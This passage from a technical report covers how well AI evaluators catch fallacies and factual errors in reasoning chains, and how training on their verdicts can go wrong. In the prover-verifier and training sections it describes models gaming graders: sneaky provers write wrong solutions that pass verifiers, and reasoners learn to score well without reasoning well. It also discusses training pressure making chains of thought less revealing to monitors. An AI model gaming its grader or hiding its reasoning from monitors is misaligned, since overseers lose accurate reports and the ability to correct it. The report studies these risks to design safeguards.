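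A builder without labelled debates can't train such a classifier and has little basis for overturning a majority automatically. If the minority points to a specific factual error or bad inference, the program can send the disputed claim to a retriever or prover and reopen the question only if the objection holds. Otherwise, a split vote is only a reason to lower the estimated chance that the answer is right.

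## Measuring how often evaluators catch conceptual errors and fallacies

CaCo-CoT's evaluator raised accuracy by about a point, but that gain doesn't measure how many faulty steps the evaluator caught. An evaluator can raise accuracy just by answering a question a second time, and it can find a serious error without changing accuracy if the answer was already right.

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a deliberately corrupted chain contains an invented test result at step 5, relies on it in steps 8 and 9, and still reaches the correct diagnosis of immature teratoma, a type of tumour. An evaluator that spotted the invented result would get no credit in a count of right answers, though a doctor would want to know about it.

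To measure catching directly, a builder needs chains whose steps someone has already labelled as sound or flawed.

### What to count

Comparing the evaluator's flags with the labels gives five useful figures:

- the catch rate, or recall, which is the share of flawed steps that the evaluator flags
- the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound steps that it flags
- the precision, which is the share of its flags that are right
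- how often its first flag falls on the first flawed step
- how often the reason it gives for a correct flag is the right one

Suppose 100 of 1,000 steps are flawed, and an evaluator catches 80% of the flawed steps and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flawed steps | Sound steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Passed | 20 | 810 | 830 |

Only 80 of the 170 flags, or 47%, are correct. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when errors are rare. The evaluator judges 89% of all steps correctly, but an evaluator that passed every step would score 90%.

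Precision also depends on how common errors are. If p is the share of steps that are flawed, R the catch rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

If 400 of 1,000 steps were flawed, 84% of the same evaluator's flags would be right, compared with 14% if only 20 were flawed. Test sets usually contain many errors because researchers want enough of them to measure. An evaluator's flags will therefore be less reliable in ordinary use than in the test.

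Repair of the chain starts at the first flagged step, so an evaluator should be credited with locating the first error only if it hasn't flagged a sound step before it. The evaluator's stated reason also matters because it guides the repair. An evaluator that rejects the fallacy about conduction because "iron is a poor conductor" has flagged the right step, but following its advice would add a false fact to the chain.

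### Which steps count as flawed

In the nail chain that starts from the false definition of temperature, the conclusion is also false, but it follows from the steps before it.

*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) labels a step as a factual error if any factual claim in it is incorrect or unsupported, even if the step only repeats an earlier false claim. Under that rule, the chain has two flawed steps, the definition and the conclusion. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, judge each inference as if the facts before it were true. Under their rule, the conclusion is a correct inference and only the definition is flawed. An evaluator that flagged only the definition would catch half the errors under the first rule and all of them under the second.

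The labels can also be wrong or disputed. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* used a GPT model, which was given the correct answer, to label about 10,000 steps. An evaluator that made the same conceptual errors as the GPT model would match its wrong labels and score higher than it should.

Human labellers disagree too. Jacovi and colleagues had five people label each step, and their agreement was only 0.49 for factual support and 0.46 for logic, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They moved the 18% of chains with a badly disputed step into a separate set, which makes the labels in the main test more reliable but probably makes the test easier than real use. In *MedPRMBench*, physicians independently labelled the same steps and agreed on 84.7% of them. With this much disagreement between experts, a difference of a point or two between evaluators may reflect the labels rather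 than the evaluators' ability.

### Single fallacies in 2023

*A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was among the first studies to measure directly how often language models catch fallacies. Its dataset, FALLACIES, has ten fallacious steps and ten sound ones for each of 232 types of fallacy, or 4,640 steps in all. GPT-4 drafted the fallacious steps and human experts revised them. The experts then corrected each one with as few changes as possible to produce its sound counterpart.

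In one pair, the fallacious step argues that a shop should replace a rider's broken stirrups for free because the rider had to walk ten miles home in the rain. The sound version argues that the shop should replace them because they were under warranty. Each step states its premises and conclusion, so an evaluator doesn't have to search a long chain for them.

Each model gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the step was correct, so guessing would score 50%. Most models scored between 60% and 80%, and GPT-4 did best with 87.7%.

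Most models did worse on formal fallacies, where the structure of the argument is invalid, than on informal ones, where the fault is in the content. An example of a formal fallacy is "if you have a pinna, you can hear; you have no pinna; therefore you cannot hear". GPT-3.5 scored 74.1% on formal fallacies and 87.9% on informal ones. (These figures follow the paper's table; its text swaps them.) GPT-4 was an exception, scoring 88.2% on formal fallacies and 87.2% on informal ones.

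At 87.7% accuracy per step, GPT-4 would judge every step correctly in only 52% of five-step chains (0.877⁵) if its errors were independent. Real errors probably cluster in hard chains, which would raise that figure for the same average accuracy. But it would be lowered by the fact that steps in real chains seldom state their premises so clearly.

The scores also combine missed errors and false alarms. For example, GPT-4 rejected the supposedly sound inference that, because rainstorms cause floods, something often seen in rainstorms can be seen during floods. A strict reader might agree with GPT-4, because the thing may appear only in storms that don't cause floods. Minimal repairs can improve a flawed argument but still leave it weak.

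Recognizing that a step was wrong was much easier than naming the fallacy. Given a fallacious step and the list of 232 types, GPT-4 chose the right type 35.0% of the time. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, scored 78.1% at telling sound steps from fallacious ones but only 4.2% at naming the fallacy. This doesn't prove that its reasons were bad, since a model could explain what is wrong with an argument without knowing the textbook name for the fallacy, but it is a good reason to check the explanations separately.

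### Newer models and sound arguments that look fallacious

In 2023, giving the models a definition of the relevant fallacy lowered most models' scores. More detailed guidance has since had some success. Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Follow My Lead*, broke the description of each of the 232 fallacies into a series of yes-or-no questions. They report that their methods improved Claude Sonnet 4's performance at naming fallacies by 20.7%, but GPT-4o's by only 3.4%. They used one example per fallacy, so if these are percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4 named about 48 more fallacies correctly and GPT-4o about 8 more.

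More reasoning does not guarantee better detection of fallacies. *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025) tested nine models on whether sentences contained a fallacy. DeepSeek V3 and Grok-2, which answer without a long chain of reasoning, did better overall than reasoning models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 with extended thinking. The reasoning models tended to flag more sentences that contained no fallacy, perhaps because they spent longer looking for one.

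Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, argue that the usual tests understate this problem. Many fallacies are bad versions of a good pattern of argument. Citing a talk-show host on the climate is a fallacious appeal to authority, but citing a climatologist is reasonable. A detector that flagged every appeal to authority would catch the first and wrongly reject the second. It would still do well on a test without sound appeals to authority, and the usual tests contain few sound arguments that share a pattern with a fallacy. In a sample of 183 supposedly non-fallacious items from four benchmarks, two annotators found only three such arguments.

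So Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write more look-alikes. The table shows how often each detector wrongly flagged ordinary items from one benchmark's non-fallacious class and how often it flagged the new look-alikes. The researchers trained ModernBERT, a small model, on the benchmark and prompted the other detectors.

| Detector | Ordinary items flagged | Sound look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
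| ModernBERT | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

The size of the gap depends on the prompt. These prompts made the detector name a fallacy or answer "none", but when the researchers asked only whether there was a fallacy, all three prompted models flagged the look-alikes less often than the ordinary items. A comparison with sound arguments built on a different pattern is more stable. Sonnet 5 applied a fallacy's name 31.0 percentage points more often to its look-alikes than to these other arguments. The detectors recognised the pattern but often failed to distinguish sound uses of it from fallacious ones.

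The prompted models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the arguments were everyday ones rather than steps from a model's chain. The rates would probably differ for an evaluator that could reason first. But a test that uses the nail question still needs a sound argument from conduction, such as "iron conducts heat better than wood, so in a cool room the nail will feel colder to the hand", because an evaluator that has learned to reject arguments from conduction would reject this one along with the fallacy.

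None of these studies repeats the yes-or-no test from 2023, so we can't tell from them how much newer models have improved on GPT-4's 87.7%. Their results show that false alarms deserve as much attention as missed errors.

### Separate labels for facts and logic

A test that uses knowledge-intensive questions has to cover facts as well as inferences. Jacovi and colleagues built REVEAL to do both. Its main set contains 1,002 chains, with 3,360 steps, that three language models wrote in answer to 704 questions, so any mistakes in the chains are the models' own. Some questions need two facts in sequence, some concern sport, and some ask for estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week.

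The labellers first decided whether each step stated a fact, drew an inference or did both. They compared the facts with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia and marked each as fully supported, partly supported, contradicted or unsupported. Separately, they judged whether each inference followed from the question and the earlier steps. In one example, a chain gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference is correct.

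By these labels, 77.3% of the chains contained a factual step without full support, and 18.5% contained a bad inference. Only 200 of the 1,002 chains were correct throughout.

The next table shows how well five verifiers reproduced the labels when given the Wikipedia paragraphs. The scores are macro F1, as in the tests of MATP. The T5 classifier is a smaller model trained to judge whether one text supports another.

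| Verifier | Facts: supported or not | Facts: supported, contradicted or neither | Inference: correct or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 65.2 | 50.4 | 59.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| PaLM 2 | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 |
| T5 classifier | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 |

All five verifiers were better at deciding whether the evidence supported a fact than at judging inferences, and the prompted models tended to approve bad inferences. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that models writing chains struggle more with facts, while verifiers struggle more with logic. But the conclusion about verifiers depends on the factual test having only two labels, supported and unsupported. When the verifiers also had to distinguish facts the evidence contradicted from facts it didn't settle, all four prompted models scored lower on facts than on logic. Choosing among three labels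 is harder than choosing between two, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

These verifiers date from 2022 and 2023, and current models would surely score higher. The benefit of judging each step separately is a more durable finding. PaLM 2 scored 61.9 when it judged a whole chain at once, and 76.4 when it judged the steps separately and a program rejected any chain with a bad step. GPT-3 improved from 35.6 to 71.9 with the same change. About 80% of the chains were faulty, so a rule that called every chain faulty would have scored 44, higher than three of the four models that judged whole chains at once.

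### Medical reasoning

*MedPRMBench* is a newer and much larger test. It has 6,500 medical questions, each with one sound and one flawed chain of reasoning. Language models created the flawed chains by introducing up to three of 14 types of error, such as a replaced medical fact, an altered number or a missing safety check. A program confirmed that the text had changed in the right places, and 86 physicians reviewed the results.

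The main score, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding flawed steps and one for recognising sound steps. The table shows five prompted models and a small Qwen3-8B model that the researchers trained on similar chains. All the figures come from the flawed chains.

| Evaluator | Flawed steps flagged | First flawed step flagged | Sound steps wrongly flagged | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
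| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 83.0% | about 26% | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 83.4% | about 31% | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.5% | 67.8% | about 15% | 63.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 89.9% | 84.1% | 39.0 |
| Meditron3-8B | 9.7% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 75.7% | 92.3% | 4.8% | 86.6 |

The three approximate false-alarm rates are estimated from the PRMScore and the catch rate, assuming that about 38% of the steps were flawed. The trained model's published scores imply that share. The same arithmetic reproduces the published PRMScores of QwQ-32B and Meditron3-8B to within half a point.

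QwQ-32B has the highest catch rate in the table, but it is not a useful evaluator because it also rejects five of every six sound steps. Its 89.9% score for catching the first flawed step is also weak evidence of skill, since this measure ignores earlier false flags. The trained model located the first error in 89.0% of chains even under the strict count.

Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged the first flawed step far more often than flawed steps in general. It may have treated later steps as correct consequences of the first mistake. If so, the labelling rule explains part of its low catch rate.

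GPT-5.4 has the best PRMScore of the prompted models, but many of its flags would be wrong where errors are rare. In 1,000 steps with 100 flawed, it would raise about 79 correct flags and 234 false ones, so only about a quarter would be right. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a sound step is easier to doubt in a flawed chain than in a sound one. The trained model wrongly flagged 4.8% of the sound steps in flawed chains, but raised a false alarm in only 2.0% of the sound chains. A builder should therefore measure false alarms on sound chains too.

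The trained model had an advantage over the others because the same procedure produced the errors in both its training data and the test. *MedPRMBench* acknowledges that constructed errors may differ from natural ones. A model can learn to recognize inserted errors and still miss the mistakes a reasoner makes on its own.

Its results also illustrate that an evaluator can catch errors without improving answers much. Using the trained model's scores to weight a vote among 64 chains per question raised accuracy by only 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points over an unweighted vote. The evaluator would have seemed to do very little if judged only by final answers.

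Mathematics benchmarks such as ProcessBench, which measures whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution, are a poor substitute for a test of conceptual errors and fallacies. Of the mathematics-trained evaluators that *MedPRMBench* could properly test, the best caught only 31.7% of the flawed medical steps. A mathematical error is often visible in the working itself, while finding an error in a medical chain may require knowing that a drug is unsafe for the patient.

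### Whether conceptual errors are harder to catch

The results by error type suggest that conceptual errors can be harder to catch than numerical ones. The trained medical model caught 97.5% of steps with an altered number but only 67.2% of those with a replaced medical fact. It did about as badly on missing safety checks (68.8%) and worse on missing prerequisites (53.4%), where nothing in the text is false and the evaluator has to detect that something is missing. *MedPRMBench* gives these rates only for the trained model, which has 8 billion parameters and may have less medical knowledge than GPT-5.4. The benchmark's scores for other models by error type don't show whether those models have the same gap, because the scores cover every step in any chain containing that type of error, and many chains contain several types.

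In REVEAL, by contrast, verifiers were better at judging whether evidence supported a fact than at judging an inference. But those verifiers were given the evidence, while the medical evaluators had to rely on what they knew. So conceptual errors seem to be hard to catch when the evaluator lacks the relevant fact and fairly easy when it is given a passage that settles the question, whereas inferences can be hard to judge in either case.

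This suggests that retrieval should help by letting the verifier read the relevant facts instead of recalling them. REVEAL doesn't measure that benefit, because its verifiers always received the evidence. It does show one drawback, which is that the retrieved evidence can fail to support true steps. The evidence left 38.6% of the factual steps unsupported, and when Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 of these by hand, 19 were false and 21 were true. The true steps were usually unsupported because the evidence was relevant but needed more background knowledge to interpret, or because the search had found the wrong paragraphs.

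An evaluator that treated every unsupported claim as an error would therefore have been wrong about half the time, so an evaluator should search again before rejecting an unsupported step. To measure what retrieval adds for a particular task, the builder can run the same evaluator on the same labelled steps with and without documents, then compare the catch rates and false alarms.

### Corrections that spoil right answers

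When an evaluator flags a problem, many systems have a model revise the answer, which can make it worse. Hong and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that language models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback. In the extreme case, the small Llama model mentioned earlier changed every unanimous answer it had to criticise.

Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the revision corrects, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The accuracy afterwards is

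a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

The revision helps only if

c / s > a / (1 − a)

If a reasoner is right half the time, revision raises its accuracy only by correcting wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. If the reasoner is right 90% of the time, the correction rate must be more than nine times the spoiling rate. For example, a revision step that spoils 5% of the right answers must fix more than 45% of the wrong ones. The same evaluator can therefore help a weak reasoner and harm a strong one, so a builder who upgrades the reasoner has to measure again.

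Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, measured how easily a bad argument can talk a model out of a right answer. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly and on which it did not give in to a bare false claim. They then presented up to three fallacious arguments for the false claim and asked the question again after each. One argument held that silicon must be the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, because sand is mostly silicon dioxide. (The most abundant is oxygen.)

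On one set of questions, averaged over ten types of fallacy, DeepSeek-V3 avoided switching to a wrong answer in 90.4% of cases, GPT-4 in 70.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B in 45.0%. The rates varied widely by type of fallacy. GPT-4 avoided switching in only 39.2% of cases against false appeals to authority, and Llama-3.1-405B in 19.3% against equivocation, where an argument uses one word in two senses.

These arguments were written to mislead and could include invented facts, so an honest evaluator that has made a mistake should be less persuasive. The models tested were also older, and larger models in the same family were misled less often. However, the test excluded every case in which the model changed its answer in response to the bare claim, so the share of all right answers lost would be higher. The results matter most for systems that send the evaluator's criticism back to the reasoner. A reasoner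 that can't check a criticism has little way to tell whether it is correct, and one that defers to authority may be especially likely to accept criticism labelled as coming from an expert reviewer.

As with an outvoted model's objection, the system should revise the answer only if a retriever or prover bears the criticism out.

### Testing an evaluator before relying on it

A builder can test an evaluator as follows:

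1. Collect chains that the actual reasoner wrote for realistic questions, including some with right answers and some with wrong ones. Have two people who know the subject label each step for truth and for support, without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. Write down beforehand how to label a step that repeats or builds on an earlier error.
2. Add damaged copies of sound chains to cover errors that are too rare in the natural ones, such as missing safety checks. Also add sound arguments that resemble common fallacies. Report the results on natural and constructed errors separately.
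3. Settle the prompt, the model and any threshold on one part of the collection, and test on the rest.
4. For each type of error, record how many flawed steps the evaluator flags, and read its reasons for the ones it catches. Record how many sound steps it flags, how many wholly sound chains it passes without a flag, and how often it locates the first error under the strict count.
5. Work out the precision from the share of flawed steps expected in real use, not the share in the test.
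6. Run the whole system, including any revision, and count the answers it corrects and the answers it spoils.

The test needs a fair number of flawed steps. If an evaluator catches 40 out of 50, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. With 400 out of 500, the range narrows to between 76% and 83%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because steps from the same chain tend to be alike. For the same reason, 50 errors spread over 50 chains give a more precise estimate than 50 errors in ten chains.

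An evaluator whose flags trigger an automatic rewrite needs a much lower false-alarm rate than one whose flags go to a person for review.

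## Training models on an evaluator's verdicts

A developer can use an evaluator's verdicts to train the reasoner, as well as to choose which answer a system returns. In reinforcement learning, the reasoner writes many chains, a grader scores each one, and the training program adjusts the reasoner's weights so that high-scoring chains become more likely.

Training a model on an evaluator's verdicts makes the evaluator's mistakes more serious. Suppose that on the nail question the reasoner uses the fallacy about conduction in 10% of its chains and the sound argument in the rest, and that the evaluator scores the fallacy 0.9 and the sound argument 0.8. A system that draws four chains and returns the highest-scoring one will return the fallacy 34% of the time. But if each round of training multiplies each kind of chain's share in proportion to its score, the fallacy will make up 54% of chains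 after 20 rounds and 98% after 50.

A developer can avoid relying on an evaluator by rewarding only right answers. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this method as giving a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The method works only in fields where answers can be checked reliably, such as mathematics and programming. It also gives full reward to the nail chain that reaches C from two false premises.

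### Prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found another drawback of rewarding only right answers. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school mathematics, then gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each of its solutions. The model became more accurate, but the contractors judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly than those it had written before training. The model had begun to solve each problem in several ways, and later in training its solutions became largely unintelligible.

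Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, could check. Depending on its prompt, the prover should write either correct solutions that the verifier accepts (the "helpful" role) or incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts (the "sneaky" role). Ideally, the verifier would accept everything from the helpful prover and reject every incorrect solution.

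Each round of training has two stages:

1. The researchers train a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover against this verifier, starting again from its original weights.

The prover and the verifier train on separate halves of a set of problems with known answers. The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role:

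- if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role, the reward is V′
- if V′ is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role, the reward is −V′
- otherwise, the reward is −1

Suppose the average score is 2 and the prover is in its helpful role. A correct solution that scores 3 gets a reward of 1, an incorrect one that scores 2.3 gets −0.3, and a correct one that scores 1.8 gets −1. The reward can therefore be lower for a correct but unconvincing solution than for an incorrect but convincing one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a reward that put correctness first worked less well. They suspect that the correctness-first reward led the two roles to adopt different styles, so the verifier could tell the roles apart without learning to recognise errors.

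Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. After the first round, separate attacks of up to 8,000 training steps failed against verifiers trained with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers trained with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained exploitable until round four, and training was unstable with a ten-thousandth. A verifier trained with as much compute as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a similar prover can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

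By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's. The helpful prover was substantially more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

The researchers also tried rewarding the prover based on the verifier's score alone, without the answer key. In early rounds, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20% because it learned to write incorrect solutions that scored well.

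The method may not work as well on knowledge-intensive questions. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one fairly easy set of problems and needed an answer key. Because the key labels only final answers, the verifier learns to approve chains that reach the right answer by luck, which is a bigger problem on multiple-choice questions. A small verifier can check a multiplication, but it knows fewer facts than the prover. On physics questions, the prover could raise its score by repeating misconceptions that the verifier shares, such as the false definition of temperature.

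### DeepSeekMath-V2

A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a verifier to grade whole proofs. It lists the faults it finds, then gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs to provide the labels. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, the verifier earns

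R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward became

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_format checks the layout of the response and R_meta is the meta-verifier's score. Because the terms multiply, an invented fault now costs the verifier some of its reward even if it gives the right score.

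The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's own scores remained as accurate as before. But the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, so an independent judge might have found a smaller improvement.

The third role is the generator, which writes a proof and then grades it. When prompted to do both at once, it had tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. Its reward is

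R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z)

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z measures the generator's own analysis and is high only if its score matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier accepts its reasons. If the layout is correct and any faults it names are real, the extreme cases are as follows:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
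| 1 | Correct | 1.00 |
| 1 | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| 0 | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| 0 | Correct | 0 |

So the generator receives some reward for admitting a failure and none for denying it. But a bad proof that gets past the verifier can receive the full reward, and there is no answer key to correct the mistake, much as in the experiment where Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover with the verifier's score alone. The method therefore depends on improving the verifier as the generator improves.

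Each round of training starts with the verifier. The generator then starts from the verifier's weights and learns to write proofs, and the next verifier starts from a model that combines both abilities. New proofs also need new labels, which a program can produce:

1. The verifier analyses each proof n times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault m times, and a majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
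3. If at least k valid analyses give the proof the lowest score that any analysis gave it, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a valid fault, the label is 1. The program discards the remaining proofs or sends them to an expert.

In the last two rounds, these labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels were consistent with expert judgement when checked.

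The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Experts marked these proofs, but the model used a great deal of computation to find them. For each problem, it began with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It could then write 512 revised proofs in each of up to 16 rounds.

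DeepSeekMath-V2 also outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems without revising its proofs. This comparison is weaker evidence because DeepSeekMath-V2's own final verifier graded the proofs, and the generator had been trained to score well with verifiers from the same line.

This method suits proofs because a proof should contain nearly everything needed to check it. The labelling program treats finding no faults as evidence that there are none. If each analysis independently has a 20% chance of catching a fault, the chance that 64 analyses all miss it is less than one in a million. But if the verifier has learned the misconception that temperature is how cold a thing feels, all 64 analyses will miss an error based on it. The program will then label the chain correct and use it to train the next verifier. The meta-verifier could also confirm an invented fault in a good chain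 if it has the same misconception. For knowledge-intensive questions, the labelling would need a source of facts outside the model.

### Training on knowledge-intensive questions

*Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) trains models in agriculture, law and medicine, where answers are usually open-ended text that a program cannot easily compare with a key. The method uses structured knowledge, which is easier to verify, to automatically generate questions whose answers a program can check. It also checks the model's reasoning, because rewarding answers alone can leave the reasoning flawed. The paper reports better reasoning in the three fields without a significant loss of general ability. But if the structured knowledge contains a mistake, the training will reward the model for repeating it.

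Other work trains one model as both reasoner and evaluator. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) treats writing solutions and checking them as separate training objectives. It reports that rewarding only the checking produced a model that reasoned about as well as one from ordinary training, and that its written reasoning was better. A developer could combine this with automatically generated questions about law or medicine, but a single model would have the same misconceptions in both roles.

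### Whether to reward the chain itself

If a model is rewarded only for right answers, a sound chain earns the same reward as a flawed one that happens to reach the right answer, and the reward doesn't show which step was wrong. Rewarding good steps should teach the model to reason soundly. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes this criticism and describes a simple test of whether a chain is verifiable, in which a verifier reads the question and the chain and has to predict the answer.

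The objection is that a grader can reward only what it is shown. A model that reasons well and a model that writes convincing text can earn the same score, so training may produce either. If it produces the second, the chain will reveal less about how the model reached its answer. This matters to developers because they read chains to detect misbehaviour. They call a model monitorable if a reader can tell from its reasoning and actions what it is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that monitorability may be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Research has found that enough training pressure on chains can make them less revealing.

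In September 2026 OpenAI published initial guidelines for reinforcement learning in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. One guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express's article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The blogger thezvi, responding in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists this rule without disputing it. thezvi calls the guidelines as a whole a good aspirational list, but not enough to show that training a sufficiently advanced system is safe.

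The rule is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which predates the guidelines, examines training runs in which OpenAI had given its graders access to the chains. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models.

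OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant. The reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern. Much of the remaining concern is about rare remarks. If the grader penalises a remark that appears in 0.1% of the chains it sees, this would affect only 15 samples in a million across the whole run (the review's figure is ten times higher). That is probably too few to change an average score, but in a very large run it might be enough to teach the model to omit the remark.

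Redwood Research also argues against focusing too much on this rule, because other kinds of training may affect chains of reasoning more. Rewarding a model's outputs can change how it writes its reasoning, and a model trained on an earlier model's text may inherit the earlier model's habits.

An earlier OpenAI study, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, found that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. But in November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain. They expect chains to become harder to monitor as models improve. The two results are compatible because the later study measured indirect signs of monitorability, which Pachocki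 and colleagues call imperfect. Together, the results suggest that hiding the chain from graders is a sensible precaution but may not be enough.

Much of this dispute comes from wanting one text to be both a sound argument and a true record of the model's process. Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating the two by letting one model reason freely and training another to turn its reasoning into a clear justification. Graders would then score only the justification. It makes sense to grade DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs for the same reason, since a proof is what the user asked for. Readers could not rely on the justification to learn about the model's process, and the side effects that Redwood Research describes could still change the ungraded chain.

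### Safeguards

A developer who trains on an evaluator's verdicts should keep a second evaluator out of training, preferably one from a different model family. If the training evaluator's average score rises from 0.70 to 0.95 while the held-out evaluator's stays near 0.70, the reasoner has probably learned to score well with the training evaluator rather than to reason better. The held-out evaluator loses its value if the developer repeatedly uses it to choose between versions of the reasoner, because this favors versions that benefit from its mistakes too.

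The two evaluators may share a misconception, so people who know the subject should also check a sample of the explanations without seeing the scores. Part of the sample should come from the highest-scoring explanations, because training makes explanations like these more common. The rest should be chosen at random. If 300 randomly chosen explanations contain no serious faults, the true rate of such faults is probably below 1%.

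The answer and the reasoning should also have separate rewards. The grader for the answer should see only the answer, and the grader for the reasoning should see only the explanation written for the user. If the two rewards were added with equal weights, a polished argument for the wrong answer that the nail is colder would earn half the maximum reward. Multiplying them would give that argument nothing, but it would also cancel the reward for a right answer whenever the evaluator wrongly rejected a sound explanation.

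Whichever rule they use, developers should record the two scores separately throughout training. If the reasoning score keeps rising while the share of right answers falls, as happened when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only the verifier's score, developers should stop and retrain the evaluator. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also evaluates monitorability during training. These evaluations could reveal a change in the chains that neither score measures.
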